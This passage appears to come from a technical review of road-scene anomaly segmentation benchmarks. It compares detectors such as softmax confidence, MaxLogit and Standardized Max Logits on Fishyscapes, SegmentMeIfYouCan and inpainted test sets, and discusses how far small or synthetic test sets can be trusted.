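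The measured 4.3 is far below that. Single-layer density scored 3.0, also well below its lower limit of 7.5, and the nearest-neighbour method scored 3.5 against a limit of 8.4. Softmax confidence and Bayesian DeepLab scored close to their limits, with 1.8 against 1.7 and 9.8 against 10.0. Rarity could explain most of the fall in AP for softmax confidence and Bayesian DeepLab, but only part of it for the feature-based methods.

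Besides pasting, small objects and unfamiliar settings may contribute to the remainder. Blum and colleagues note that many Lost and Found images contain only very small objects. The streets also differ, since the photographs come from housing areas, industrial areas and large parking lots. A feature-based method can give an unfamiliar parking lot as high an anomaly score as an unfamiliar object. Even Bayesian DeepLab had an FPR95 of 38.5% on these images, compared with 15.5% on Static, and FPR95 does not depend on how rare anomalies are.

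The Web comparison is therefore the better evidence about giveaways, because its streets stayed the same. The Lost and Found comparison is more practical, because it shows that results on Static would not have led anyone to choose the right detector. Of the 11 variants that Blum and colleagues tested, minimum-over-layers density ranked first on Static and fifth on Lost and Found, while Dirichlet DeepLab went from seventh to first.

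Dirichlet DeepLab is not a safe choice either. It uses Cityscapes void regions as example outliers in training, and its FPR95 on Lost and Found was 47.4%. Its results varied so much between Web sets that Blum and colleagues suspect it fits particular types of object. They judged none of the methods accurate enough for safety-critical use.

### Do generated images settle the complaint?

Newer test sets use diffusion models, which generate images from text, to add objects to photographs. The user marks a region and describes what should appear there, and the model fills it in to match its surroundings. This technique, called inpainting, removes much of the problem with edges and lighting, but it is still unclear whether scores on synthetic objects carry over to real ones.

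De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, describe a pipeline called POC that works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts finds "the road", and the program picks a region of random size and position within it.
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion fills the region from a prompt such as "A good photo of" followed by the object's name.
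3. The segmentation model outlines the new object, which supplies the label. If it finds no such object, the program discards the image.
4. The program blends the new object back into the original photograph with a soft border, which undoes accidental changes elsewhere, for example to lane markings, and keeps some of the shadow or reflection around the object.

Stable Diffusion adapts the object's lighting to the scene, which is most noticeable at night. It also adjusts size to some extent, making a bird smaller than a garbage bin in the same region, although objects tend to fill the available space. De Jorge and colleagues asked people to compare images with road-guided and random placement. Participants preferred the guided version 43% of the time and the random one 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest.

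The third step may make the test easier because it excludes from the test set any object that the segmentation model cannot detect, and some of those objects may be realistic but hard to see.

Recent criticism focuses on geometry. *ClimaOoD* (2025) repeats the old complaint that pasted objects clash with a scene's scale and lighting, and adds that text-to-image models lack physical grounding, so the objects they generate can appear in the wrong place or perspective. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a 3D box that fixes the object's position and size in the scene. It uses a single reference photograph to insert the object into the camera image and the laser scan together. Better geometry does not establish whether a detector reacts to the inserted object as it would to a real one.

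In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) inpainted unknown objects into street scenes and tested 40 segmentation networks on them. They report that the results correlate strongly with those on SegmentMeIfYouCan's real photographs, which suggests that generated images can rank networks usefully. But the problem in Fishyscapes arose between different ways of scoring anomalies, and a comparison across networks may not reveal it.

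De Jorge and colleagues tested the realism of inpainted animals by training networks on street scenes that contained them, then testing the networks on real photographs of animals. Segmenter, a transformer network, reached an mIoU of 93.1%, close to the 94.8% it reached with real training images. DeepLabv3+ reached only 30.4%, against 80.6% with real training images. It also transferred poorly to real photographs of classes it had learned from real Cityscapes images, so the generated animals are not the only cause of its low score. How well generated animals substitute for real ones seems to depend on the network.

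They also made three test sets with the same 25 kinds of unknown object, such as wild animals and garbage bags. One uses Cityscapes streets, another uses Indian streets from the IDD dataset, and the third uses night, fog, rain and snow scenes from ACDC. Like Fishyscapes, the sets include inserted objects of known classes as a control. The table gives the AP of two detectors trained on pasted example outliers: Mask2Anomaly, which classifies whole regions, and RPL, which adds a detection module to a fixed segmentation network.

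| Detector | Generated, Cityscapes | Generated, India | Generated, bad weather and night | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.9 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 64.5 |
| RPL | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 | 58.4 |

In the first three columns, the kinds of object stay the same while the streets change, which is rarely possible with real photographs. De Jorge and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to domain shift. Anomalous pixels kept their high scores in every set, but normal pixels scored higher in unfamiliar conditions. For example, Mask2Anomaly scored the night sky as anomalous before it was trained on outliers.

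The last column shows that testing only on generated images can overstate how well a method detects real hazards. Before training on outliers, Mask2Anomaly had almost the same AP on the generated Cityscapes images (35.4) as on the real hazards (36.8). Afterwards, its AP was 93.9 on the generated images but only 64.5 on the real ones, and its FPR95 was 0.5% on the generated images and 13.1% on the real ones. Smaller objects and different streets probably account for some of the gap, as they did in 2019.

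## What did tests on real photographs of road hazards show?

The real photographs in Fishyscapes come from *Lost and Found*, an older dataset with a different purpose. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) created it to help self-driving cars notice cargo that had fallen onto the road. They cite a 2004 report that road debris caused 25,000 crashes a year in the United States.

### Staged hazards and borrowed labels

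For *Lost and Found*, the researchers put objects such as a pallet, a football and a tyre in the road and drove towards them with two cameras mounted 21 cm apart. The dataset has 112 video sequences from 13 locations, with 37 types of obstacle. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, for a total of 2,104.

Pinggera and colleagues tested detectors that need no list of classes. Their own method compares two camera views to determine whether each patch of surface lies flat like a road or rises from it. It could detect objects 5 cm high from 20 metres away. They left some flatter objects out of the scoring because they considered them harmless.

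For a detector of this kind, a child in the road is an obstacle like any other, so it made sense to include children and bicycles among the hazards. This became a problem when others used the labels to test anomaly segmentation, because a network scores worse if it correctly recognises a child as a person and so gives it a low anomaly score. Chan and colleagues add that the labels are inconsistent, because children count as anomalies while other people do not. They removed the affected images and some invalid labels, which cut the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) still lists the children and bicycles among the dataset's weaknesses.

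Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, found that some of their detector's apparent false alarms were real unexpected objects, such as a garbage bin, that the annotators had not labeled.

They also thought the dataset covered too few objects and settings, so they made their own, RoadAnomaly, from 60 web photographs of animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads. An older detector had been trained to reconstruct patches of Cityscapes road and flagged whatever it reconstructed badly. It performed worse on roads with a different texture, a problem that later tests confirmed.

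### The two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan

In 2021, Chan and colleagues extended RoadAnomaly and added a second dataset for obstacles:

| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 327 |
| Types of object | 26 | 31 |
| True components | 262 | 388 |
| Anomalous pixels | 13.8% | 0.12% |
| Normal pixels | 82.2% | 39.1% |
| Component size, in pixels | 122 to 883,319 | 18 to 77,435 |
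| Where the objects are | Anywhere in the scene | On the road ahead |
| Source | Web photographs from around the world | Staged scenes in Germany and Switzerland |

RoadAnomaly21 was made by discarding poor images from the original 60, correcting labels and adding 68 new photographs. In the test images, the anomalies are only animals in 59, only vehicles in 23, both animals and vehicles in seven, and only other things, such as cones and tents, in 11. Every image has a different setting. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that some anomalies are in the sky, so they are not necessarily hazards.

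For RoadObstacle21, the researchers placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road. They took 222 photographs for the benchmark and reused 105 from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020). Images of the same scene show the object at noticeably different distances. Lost and Found is much more repetitive, and one of its sequences has 18 nearly identical test images.

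The obstacle track is partly a response to the anomaly track's fuzzy class boundaries, since the task is only to determine whether part of the road is drivable. It also avoids the problem of void regions in Cityscapes, which a network sees in training without learning a label for them.

The tracks overlap more than their definitions require. Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that also count as anomalies, so that they could test anomaly detectors fairly. The obstacle track therefore doesn't test whether a detector would flag a known object, such as a person lying in the road.

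At least three people reviewed each labelled image. The labels can be quite fine-grained. *Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides by Chan, Lis and colleagues about the benchmark, shows, for example, a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and its horses are labelled as the anomaly, but the gaps in the carriage, the parasols and a chair in the background are labelled void.

SegmentMeIfYouCan hides its test labels. Entrants download the images, run their detectors and submit the resulting scores for evaluation. Hiding the labels prevents anyone from training on them, but the protection is weaker than in Fishyscapes, which also hides the test images. A SegmentMeIfYouCan entrant could look at the images, or even label them by hand.

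### The first results

Chan and colleagues tested 11 methods in 2021. Eight of them appear below:

| Method | Anomalies, AP | Anomalies, component F1 | Obstacles, AP | Obstacles, component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| Dropout | 28.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Void class | 36.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
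| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Mahalanobis distance, like embedding density, flags pixels whose internal features in the network were rare in training. Image resynthesis, the method from the RoadAnomaly paper, redraws the scene from the network's predicted labels and flags places where the result differs from the photograph. SynBoost adds measures of the network's uncertainty to that comparison. Maximized entropy retrains the network on example outliers so that it spreads its probabilities evenly across the known classes for such pixels.

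Maximized entropy scored far higher than the other methods on both tracks, which Chan and colleagues took as evidence that example outliers are useful. Methods borrowed from image classification, such as softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, did poorly. The gap had been much smaller on Lost and Found after known classes were removed, with an AP of 55.0 for Mahalanobis distance and 77.9 for maximized entropy. Later methods have passed 90 on the obstacle track, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

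Even the winner, maximized entropy, found only 147 of the 262 anomalies (56%) and 211 of the 388 obstacles (54%) when a detection required 50% overlap. It could still reach an AP of 85 because large objects dominate AP. Chan and colleagues grouped the objects by size and found that overlap generally improved with size, and that detectors often failed to flag a single pixel of a small object.

The detection rates were almost equal, so the difference in component F1 between the tracks (34.5 against 54.2) comes mainly from false alarms. Maximized entropy produced 421 false components in the 100 anomaly images, about four per image, and 158 in the 327 obstacle images, about one for every two images. The obstacle track evaluates only the road, so false alarms on buildings, trees and parked cars do not lower the score.

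Results also varied by type of object. Maximized entropy had an AP of 92.2 on images with only animals, 79.0 for vehicles and 51.6 for the 11 images of other objects. Its component F1 was 41.9 for animals but 16.2 for vehicles. The unknown vehicles include jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, some of which look much like known classes. The example outliers may have contributed as well, because they came from COCO, a general photograph collection in which animals are common.

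### Why did the ranking change on the road?

Dropout, the void class and embedding density all scored higher than softmax confidence on the anomaly track and lower on the obstacle track. Embedding density dropped the most, from 37.5 to 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for random scores. It produced 11,037 false components on the obstacle images, or 34 per image, even after the benchmark's filter removed the smallest ones.

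The rarity of obstacle pixels does not explain this. Embedding density had an AP of 61.7 on the filtered Lost and Found images, where obstacles make up about two and a half times as large a share of the evaluated pixels. If the detector separated obstacles from road equally well on both datasets, the smaller share of obstacle pixels alone could not lower its AP below about 39.

Chan and colleagues attribute the difference in embedding density's results on the two datasets to domain shift. They think Lost and Found resembles Cityscapes closely enough for the method to work. RoadObstacle21 has gravel, bricks, cracks and wet leaves, which are rare in Cityscapes, so the detector flags the road itself.

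Lis and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2020. The AP of embedding density fell from 71.7 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images to 2.3 on their own photographs of other road surfaces. The AP of a score based on softmax probabilities barely changed, from 27.5 to 26.2. This confirmation is only partly independent, because those 105 photographs later became part of RoadObstacle21.

A breakdown by road surface supports the explanation only in part. It gives these APs:

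| Road | Images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Embedding density | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 65.8 | 2.7 | 98.6 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 3.3 | 96.9 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4 | 84.7 | 1.8 | 94.8 |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 83.6 | 18.3 | 93.9 |
| Cracked, with snow alongside | 40 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 2.5 | 77.1 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 61.2 | 1.1 | 64.3 |
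| Wet, reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 0.1 | 43.2 |
| All | 327 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 0.8 | 85.1 |

Mahalanobis distance performs roughly as expected, well on grey asphalt and badly on cracks and glare. Its overall AP is lower than its AP on six of the seven surfaces, probably because normal pixels on a glaring wet road get higher anomaly scores than real obstacles on other surfaces.

Embedding density fails everywhere, even on plain grey asphalt, so unusual texture cannot fully explain the failures. The change of camera may also contribute, but neither group of researchers tested its effect separately.

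The methods also used different networks, which further complicates the comparison. Softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and maximized entropy used a newer version of DeepLabv3+, with an mIoU of about 90% on Cityscapes. The three methods that fell behind softmax confidence on the obstacle track all used an older version, with an mIoU of 80.3%. If the older network performs worse on new roads, part of the reversal comes from the network rather than from how the methods score anomalies. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the softmax score in the 2020 comparison also came from a DeepLab network and hardly changed.

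The main scores exclude the hardest conditions, night and extreme weather. Chan and colleagues put 85 images taken in these conditions into an extra track because the images differ so much from Cityscapes. Maximized entropy had an AP of 41.0 at night and 30.5 in a snowstorm.

The obstacle track also assumes the outline of the road is known, while a car has to find the road first. Lis and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector, which erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and looks for what has changed. On the Lost and Found test images, its FPR95 was 1.0% when they supplied the true road area and 99.1% when a segmentation network estimated it. The network had left out parts of the road, so the detector did not search those parts for obstacles. Lis and colleagues argue that missing these obstacles is still safe because a car will not drive where it detects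 no road, but this holds only if the car's planning software uses the same estimate of the road.

### What can 100 and 327 images establish?

Large differences on this benchmark are probably real, but small ones may be due to chance. Maximized entropy found 56% of the 262 anomalies. If those anomalies were a random sample of independent objects, that figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. But objects in the same photograph share lighting and background, so a detector might tend to find either all of them or none. If it did, the margin would be closer to 10 points, because the sample would effectively be 100 images.

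Comparing two detectors on the same images removes some of this uncertainty, since a hard image tends to lower both scores. The gap between APs of 85.5 and 56.4 is therefore hard to attribute to luck. A gap of one or two points could easily be luck, as could differences measured on the 11 images of "other" anomalies.

Scores can differ greatly between small sets of images, as they did between the public validation sets and the test sets. Image resynthesis had an AP of 76.4 on the 10 validation images for anomalies, but 52.3 on the test set. The road-erasing method had an AP of 90.4 on the 30 validation images for obstacles, but 52.6 on the test set. The validation images cover fewer road surfaces and types of obstacle, so chance is not the only cause of these differences.

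*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) checked the stability of scores on a new benchmark of 111 general photographs and on other benchmarks by recomputing them on 10 random subsets that each kept 90% of the images. These subsets share most of their images, so scores vary much less between them than they would between fresh samples. For a score that is a simple average, the spread between subsets is only about a third of the true sampling error.

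More frames do not necessarily provide more evidence. Bogdoll and colleagues describe Street Obstacle Sequences, a 2022 dataset, as highly redundant because its 1,129 labelled frames all come from 20 videos. RoadObstacle21 has a milder version of this problem. Its 327 images cover only seven kinds of road scene, so it provides much less evidence about new roads than about new objects.

Even when the labels are hidden, researchers can overfit to the leaderboard by favouring methods that happen to work on these particular images. If 20 equally good detectors enter, each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score will on average be about 5.6 points too high. Sharing a test set makes the detectors' errors partly the same, which reduces the effect, but repeated submissions and tuning increase it.

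Researchers can reduce this problem by making their choices on images outside the test set. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) used public validation sets to choose which saved version of its network to submit to the hidden Fishyscapes test.

Researchers have used the same photographs for more than five years. *OoDIS* (2024) relabeled them to separate individual objects but kept the same 100 anomaly images and 412 obstacle images, including the 85 from the extra track. *SAFe* (2026) still reports results on both tracks, and on a larger benchmark called ISSU. A newer collection, ComsAmy, covers more kinds of weather, but its 468 images are too few for a reliable evaluation, according to *ClimaOoD*.

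Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They say it is far too small to represent every type of anomaly, and they acknowledge that researchers may design methods that overfit to it.

One of their own experiments supports the warning. They ran most of the detectors on 491 photographs from India, many of them dark or blurry, that others had collected for detecting small obstacles with a camera and a laser scanner together. Maximized entropy had an AP of 4.9, compared with 85.1 on RoadObstacle21. SynBoost had the highest AP, 12.5, but it missed 1,009 of the 1,203 obstacles even when an overlap of just over 25% counted as a detection.

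Even if a detector found all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, and they were a random sample of what cars encounter, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or about one obstacle in 130. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, it would have to find about 30,000 obstacles without a miss.

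## Why does the largest logit detect unknown objects better than softmax confidence?

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between a network's logits. MaxLogit uses the negative of the largest logit as an anomaly score, so it also depends on how high the logits are. Unknown objects tend to get lower logits than familiar ones, so they receive higher anomaly scores. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit as a standard baseline but stressed that the formula is not a mathematical innovation. MaxLogit requires no retraining or example outliers because a segmentation network already computes the logits for every pixel.

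### What softmax confidence cancels out

Taking the logarithm of softmax confidence turns its division into a subtraction:

$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term, known as the log-sum-exp, is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most ln *K* for *K* classes, or about 2.9 for the 19 Cityscapes classes. The two terms therefore rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the information about how large they are. MaxLogit can separate pixels that have the same softmax confidence, such as those with logits of (4, 2, 1) and (1, −1, −2). Their MaxLogit scores are −4 and −1, so the second pixel ranks as more anomalous.

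*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) argues that this subtraction makes softmax confidence a biased score, because both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs. In one example, a familiar image and a photographed house number had nearly equal confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11. The paper proposes the negative log-sum-exp, or energy score, as the anomaly score. Like MaxLogit, it preserves the overall level of the logits.

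Adding the same number to every logit does not change the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine their overall level. The level can still be meaningful, partly because each training step pushes the correct class's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average logit therefore tends to stay near its starting point, usually close to zero. A high maximum then means that the network's evidence for one class is much stronger than for the average class. Training does not guarantee that an unknown object will get a low maximum, so this has to be tested experimentally.

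### When many classes look alike

Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument concerns classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look similar. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes receives a photograph of a familiar dog. It assigns a logit of 9 to ten similar breeds and 0 to the other 990 classes. For a photograph of something unknown, it assigns a logit of 6 to one class and 0 to the other 999.

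| Image | Sum of exponentials | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 82,021 | 0.10 | −9 |
| Unknown object | 1,402 | 0.29 | −6 |

Softmax confidence wrongly ranks the dog as the more anomalous of the two because the probability is split among ten breeds, even though the evidence that it is a dog is strong. MaxLogit ranks them correctly because the nine competing breeds do not lower the top logit.

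Hendrycks and colleagues checked this reasoning with a second method, KL matching. For each class, they average the softmax probabilities of all validation images that the network assigns to that class, which gives a template of how the probability usually spreads. A new image's anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its softmax probabilities and the nearest template. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A dog image whose probability is split among ten breeds then gets a low anomaly score, because the network usually splits the probability this way for dogs.

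KL matching performed about as well as MaxLogit. Its mean AUROC was 88.7% against MaxLogit's 87.2% on ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes of everyday objects), and both methods reached 85.8% on Places365 (365 types of scene). KL matching uses only the softmax probabilities, which do not preserve the level of the logits. This suggests that the probabilities of a large classifier contain much of the information needed to detect unknown objects, and that softmax confidence loses it by using only the highest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it is simpler and does not need validation images.

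### Does the advantage grow with the number of classes?

The table gives the mean AUROC of both scores for classifiers of different sizes:

| Known classes | Number of classes | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08% | 90.22% |
| Places365 | 365 | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-21K (cleaned version) | Thousands | 54.6% | 63.2% |

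The difference is negligible with ten classes, which may be why earlier researchers overlooked MaxLogit. Above ten classes, the number of classes does not predict the gain from using MaxLogit. Places365 has about a third as many classes as ImageNet-1K, but the gain on Places365 was nearly five times as large.

The choice of test images explains some of this. Half of the improvement on Places365 came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. In the most realistic of the five tests, which used real photographs of 69 unfamiliar types of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 got slightly worse, from 88% to 89%. Neither score detected these scenes well.

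Hendrycks and colleagues give the softmax mean on ImageNet-1K as 84.6% in one table and 85.2% in another, but the six individual results average about 83.8%. The true gain over softmax is therefore closer to 3.5 points than to 2.

The ImageNet-21K result comes from the ICML 2022 version of the paper. Other researchers had reported that vision transformers, a newer type of network, detected unknown images very well after training on ImageNet-21K. They tested on CIFAR images, but more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the "unknown" objects often belonged to classes in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore collected Species, a set of more than 700,000 photographs of over a thousand species that ImageNet-21K lacks.

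On Species, MaxLogit raised the mean AUROC from 54.6% to 63.2% for a ResNet, from 53.7% to 61.9% for a vision transformer and from 54.7% to 62.5% for an MLP-Mixer. The type of network made little difference. For six of the ten groups of species, the ResNet's softmax confidence scored below 50%, so it usually ranked unknown species as more familiar than known objects. We would expect this kind of reversal from the dog example.

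Hendrycks and colleagues write that MaxLogit beat softmax confidence on every test set, but their table shows two exceptions. On unknown mammals, MaxLogit scored 47.5% against 47.6% for softmax confidence with the vision transformer, and 46.3% against 48.1% with the MLP-Mixer. Where MaxLogit did score higher, it was often not much better than guessing.

MaxLogit made one of its largest gains over softmax confidence on Pascal VOC, which has only 20 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to list all the objects in each photograph, with a separate yes-or-no output for every class. MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.9%, against 74.2% for softmax confidence. If a photograph shows a person on a bicycle, the logits for both classes should be high, but softmax splits the probability between them. Softmax isn't designed for separate yes-or-no outputs, so the comparison favors MaxLogit. But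 it does show that two high logits are enough to make softmax confidence low on a familiar image.

### Why it also helps with only a dozen classes

Networks that segment driving scenes have far too few classes for the crowding seen among thousands of classes to matter. StreetHazards has 12 known classes, the later version of BDD-Anomaly has 15, and Cityscapes has 19. A few of these classes look alike, such as fence and wall, but none of the datasets has a large group of similar classes, such as a hundred breeds of dog.

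MaxLogit outperformed softmax confidence on both parts of the CAOS benchmark. On the simulated StreetHazards scenes, FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 26.5% and AUROC rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. On BDD-Anomaly, which withholds real classes, FPR95 fell from 24.5% to 14.0% and AUROC rose from 87.7% to 92.6%.

AP remained low, rising from 6.6 to 10.6 on StreetHazards and from 3.7 to 5.4 on BDD-Anomaly. A StreetHazards image has 921,600 pixels, so an FPR95 of 26.5% still means roughly 240,000 wrongly flagged pixels.

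Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the gain on streets comes from borders between known classes, where softmax confidence drops although nothing is unknown. If the "car" and "road" logits are both still high where they cross, the largest logit hardly changes while one class hands over to the other. A three-class example compares such a border with an unknown object:

| Pixel | Logits (road, car, sky) | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit score |
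|---|---|---|---|
| Border between car and road | 8, 8, 0 | 50% | −8 |
| Unknown object | 4, 1, 1 | 91% | −4 |

Softmax confidence flags the border first, and MaxLogit flags the object first.

This works only if the logits stay high at the border. If both dipped to 4, MaxLogit would give the border the same score as the unknown object. Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they call the hand-off only a potential explanation. In their example images, MaxLogit still produces many false alarms along borders, though fewer than softmax confidence does.

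Galesso and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own networks, and only part of the improvement held up:

| Dataset and network | AP, softmax | AP, MaxLogit | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, DeepLabV3 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| StreetHazards, PSPNet | 9.7 | 13.4 | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| BDD-Anomaly, DeepLabV3 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 22.5% | 15.6% |
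| BDD-Anomaly, PSPNet | 6.8 | 10.7 | 23.6% | 16.8% |

AP improved in all four cases, but FPR95 improved only on BDD-Anomaly. On StreetHazards, FPR95 got worse with both networks, even PSPNet, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used with a larger encoder.

Galesso and colleagues also tested entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over all the classes. With DeepLabV3 on StreetHazards, entropy had an AP of 11.9, more than halfway from softmax confidence's AP to MaxLogit's. Entropy does not depend on the level of the logits, so the level cannot account for all of MaxLogit's advantage in AP.

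*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern on the real road hazards of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. MaxLogit at least doubled the AP of softmax confidence with each of three smaller networks. Its FPR95 was much better with MobileNetV2 (36.2% against 48.1%), about the same with ShuffleNetV2 and worse with ResNet-50 (49.0% against 45.0%).

FPR95 depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to detect, which for MaxLogit are those with the highest logits. Detecting them requires a logit threshold so high that many normal pixels also fall below it and are flagged, especially in classes whose logits are usually low.

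### Putting the classes on the same scale

Jung and colleagues noticed that the largest logit typically falls in a different range for each predicted class. Some unknown objects that the network labels "road" have higher logits than real trains, so MaxLogit ranks the trains as more anomalous. Their method, Standardized Max Logits (SML), corrects for this in three steps.

**Standardization.** For every class, they collect the training pixels that the network assigns to it and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the largest logit. A new pixel with largest logit *L* and predicted class *c* then gets

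$$S = \frac{L - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The anomaly score is −*S*. Suppose the largest logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for pixels labelled "road", and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 for pixels labelled "train". A crate labelled "road" has a largest logit of 9, and an ordinary train pixel has 7. MaxLogit scores them −9 and −7, so the train ranks as more anomalous. After standardization, the crate scores 2 and the train scores 0.

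Border suppression marks every pixel within eight pixels of a change in the predicted class. It replaces each marked pixel's score with the average of any unmarked neighbours, then narrows the marked strip by two pixels and repeats. After four rounds, scores from both sides have spread into the border.

A blurring filter then smooths the scores by moving isolated high or low ones towards those around them. The filter samples every sixth pixel, so it reaches well beyond the nearest neighbours.

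Jung and colleagues measured the contribution of each step on the public validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found:

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 18.8 | 38.1% |
| Standardization only | 27.6 | 15.5% |
| Standardization and border suppression | 31.6 | 14.6% |
| Standardization and smoothing | 36.0 | 15.7% |
| All three steps | 36.6 | 14.5% |

Standardization causes almost all of the drop in FPR95, while smoothing contributes most of the remaining gain in AP. Border suppression has a smaller effect, adding only about half a point of AP once smoothing is applied.

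Applying border suppression and smoothing to plain softmax confidence raised AP by 1.1 points but made FPR95 3.2 points worse. If low confidence at borders were the main problem, replacing it with the confidence of nearby pixels should have helped a great deal. This result therefore counts against low border confidence as a full explanation of MaxLogit's advantage.

The test is imperfect because it combines border suppression with smoothing, and Jung and colleagues may have chosen the settings to suit SML. They attribute the result to overconfidence on the unknown objects themselves, which cleaning up the borders cannot correct. The two steps also made plain MaxLogit worse on both measures. Averaging scores across a border makes little sense when the same logit means different things on either side.

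On the hidden Fishyscapes test images, SML had an AP of 31.1 on Lost and Found, compared with 1.8 for softmax confidence. This was the best result for any method that neither retrained the segmentation network nor used example outliers. A detector trained on outliers did only slightly better on Lost and Found (31.3), but it scored much higher than SML on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static (96.8 against 53.1).

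Jung and colleagues also calculated how false alarms would affect ordinary segmentation. They set each detector to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Lost and Found, then applied the same threshold to Cityscapes validation images. Without a detector, the network had an mIoU of 80.3%. Relabelling every flagged pixel as unexpected reduced this to 68.7% with SML, but to 26.2% with MaxLogit and 19.2% with softmax confidence, which would make the segmentation almost useless.

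SML adds a modest amount of computation, increasing the time per image from 60.5 to 75.0 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Standardization alone took less than one millisecond.

The results were weaker on RoadAnomaly, where the roads and objects are more varied. SML raised AP only from 24.4 to 25.8, although FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 49.7%. One likely reason is that the means and standard deviations come from Cityscapes. If an unfamiliar road surface gets lower logits than the German roads in that dataset, standardization will make the road look anomalous. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the logits of the underlying network, and that smoothing may erase very small obstacles.

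An appendix table by Hendrycks and colleagues lists MaxLogit on Lost and Found with an AP of 38.1 and an FPR95 of 18.8%. Jung and colleagues report the same AUROC but an AP of 18.8 and an FPR95 of 38.1%, and they repeat these numbers in their ablation. Hendrycks and colleagues probably swapped the two values by mistake.

### How does MaxLogit compare in 2025 and 2026?

MaxLogit is still a common baseline. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 12 other methods on three road video datasets: the original Lost and Found, Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) and LidarSOD, which comes from India. The sIoU columns give the average overlap with the true obstacles.

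| Dataset | Score | AP | FPR95 | sIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Softmax confidence | 7.3 | 56.1% | 37.6 |
| Lost and Found | MaxLogit | 10.4 | 36.1% | 46.1 |
| SOS | Softmax confidence | 72.2 | 20.1% | 44.2 |
| SOS | MaxLogit | 74.4 | 21.0% | 53.4 |
| LidarSOD | Softmax confidence | 1.8 | 27.1% | 21.9 |
| LidarSOD | MaxLogit | 1.8 | 26.1% | 24.0 |

MaxLogit had the highest sIoU of all 13 methods on each dataset. Its detections were also much steadier from frame to frame. It scored 60.2 on SOS, compared with 13.3 for softmax confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards consistent labels for both obstacles and background. Rai and colleagues had removed obstacles under 225 pixels in Lost and Found and SOS and under 100 pixels in LidarSOD, so these results do not cover the hardest cases.

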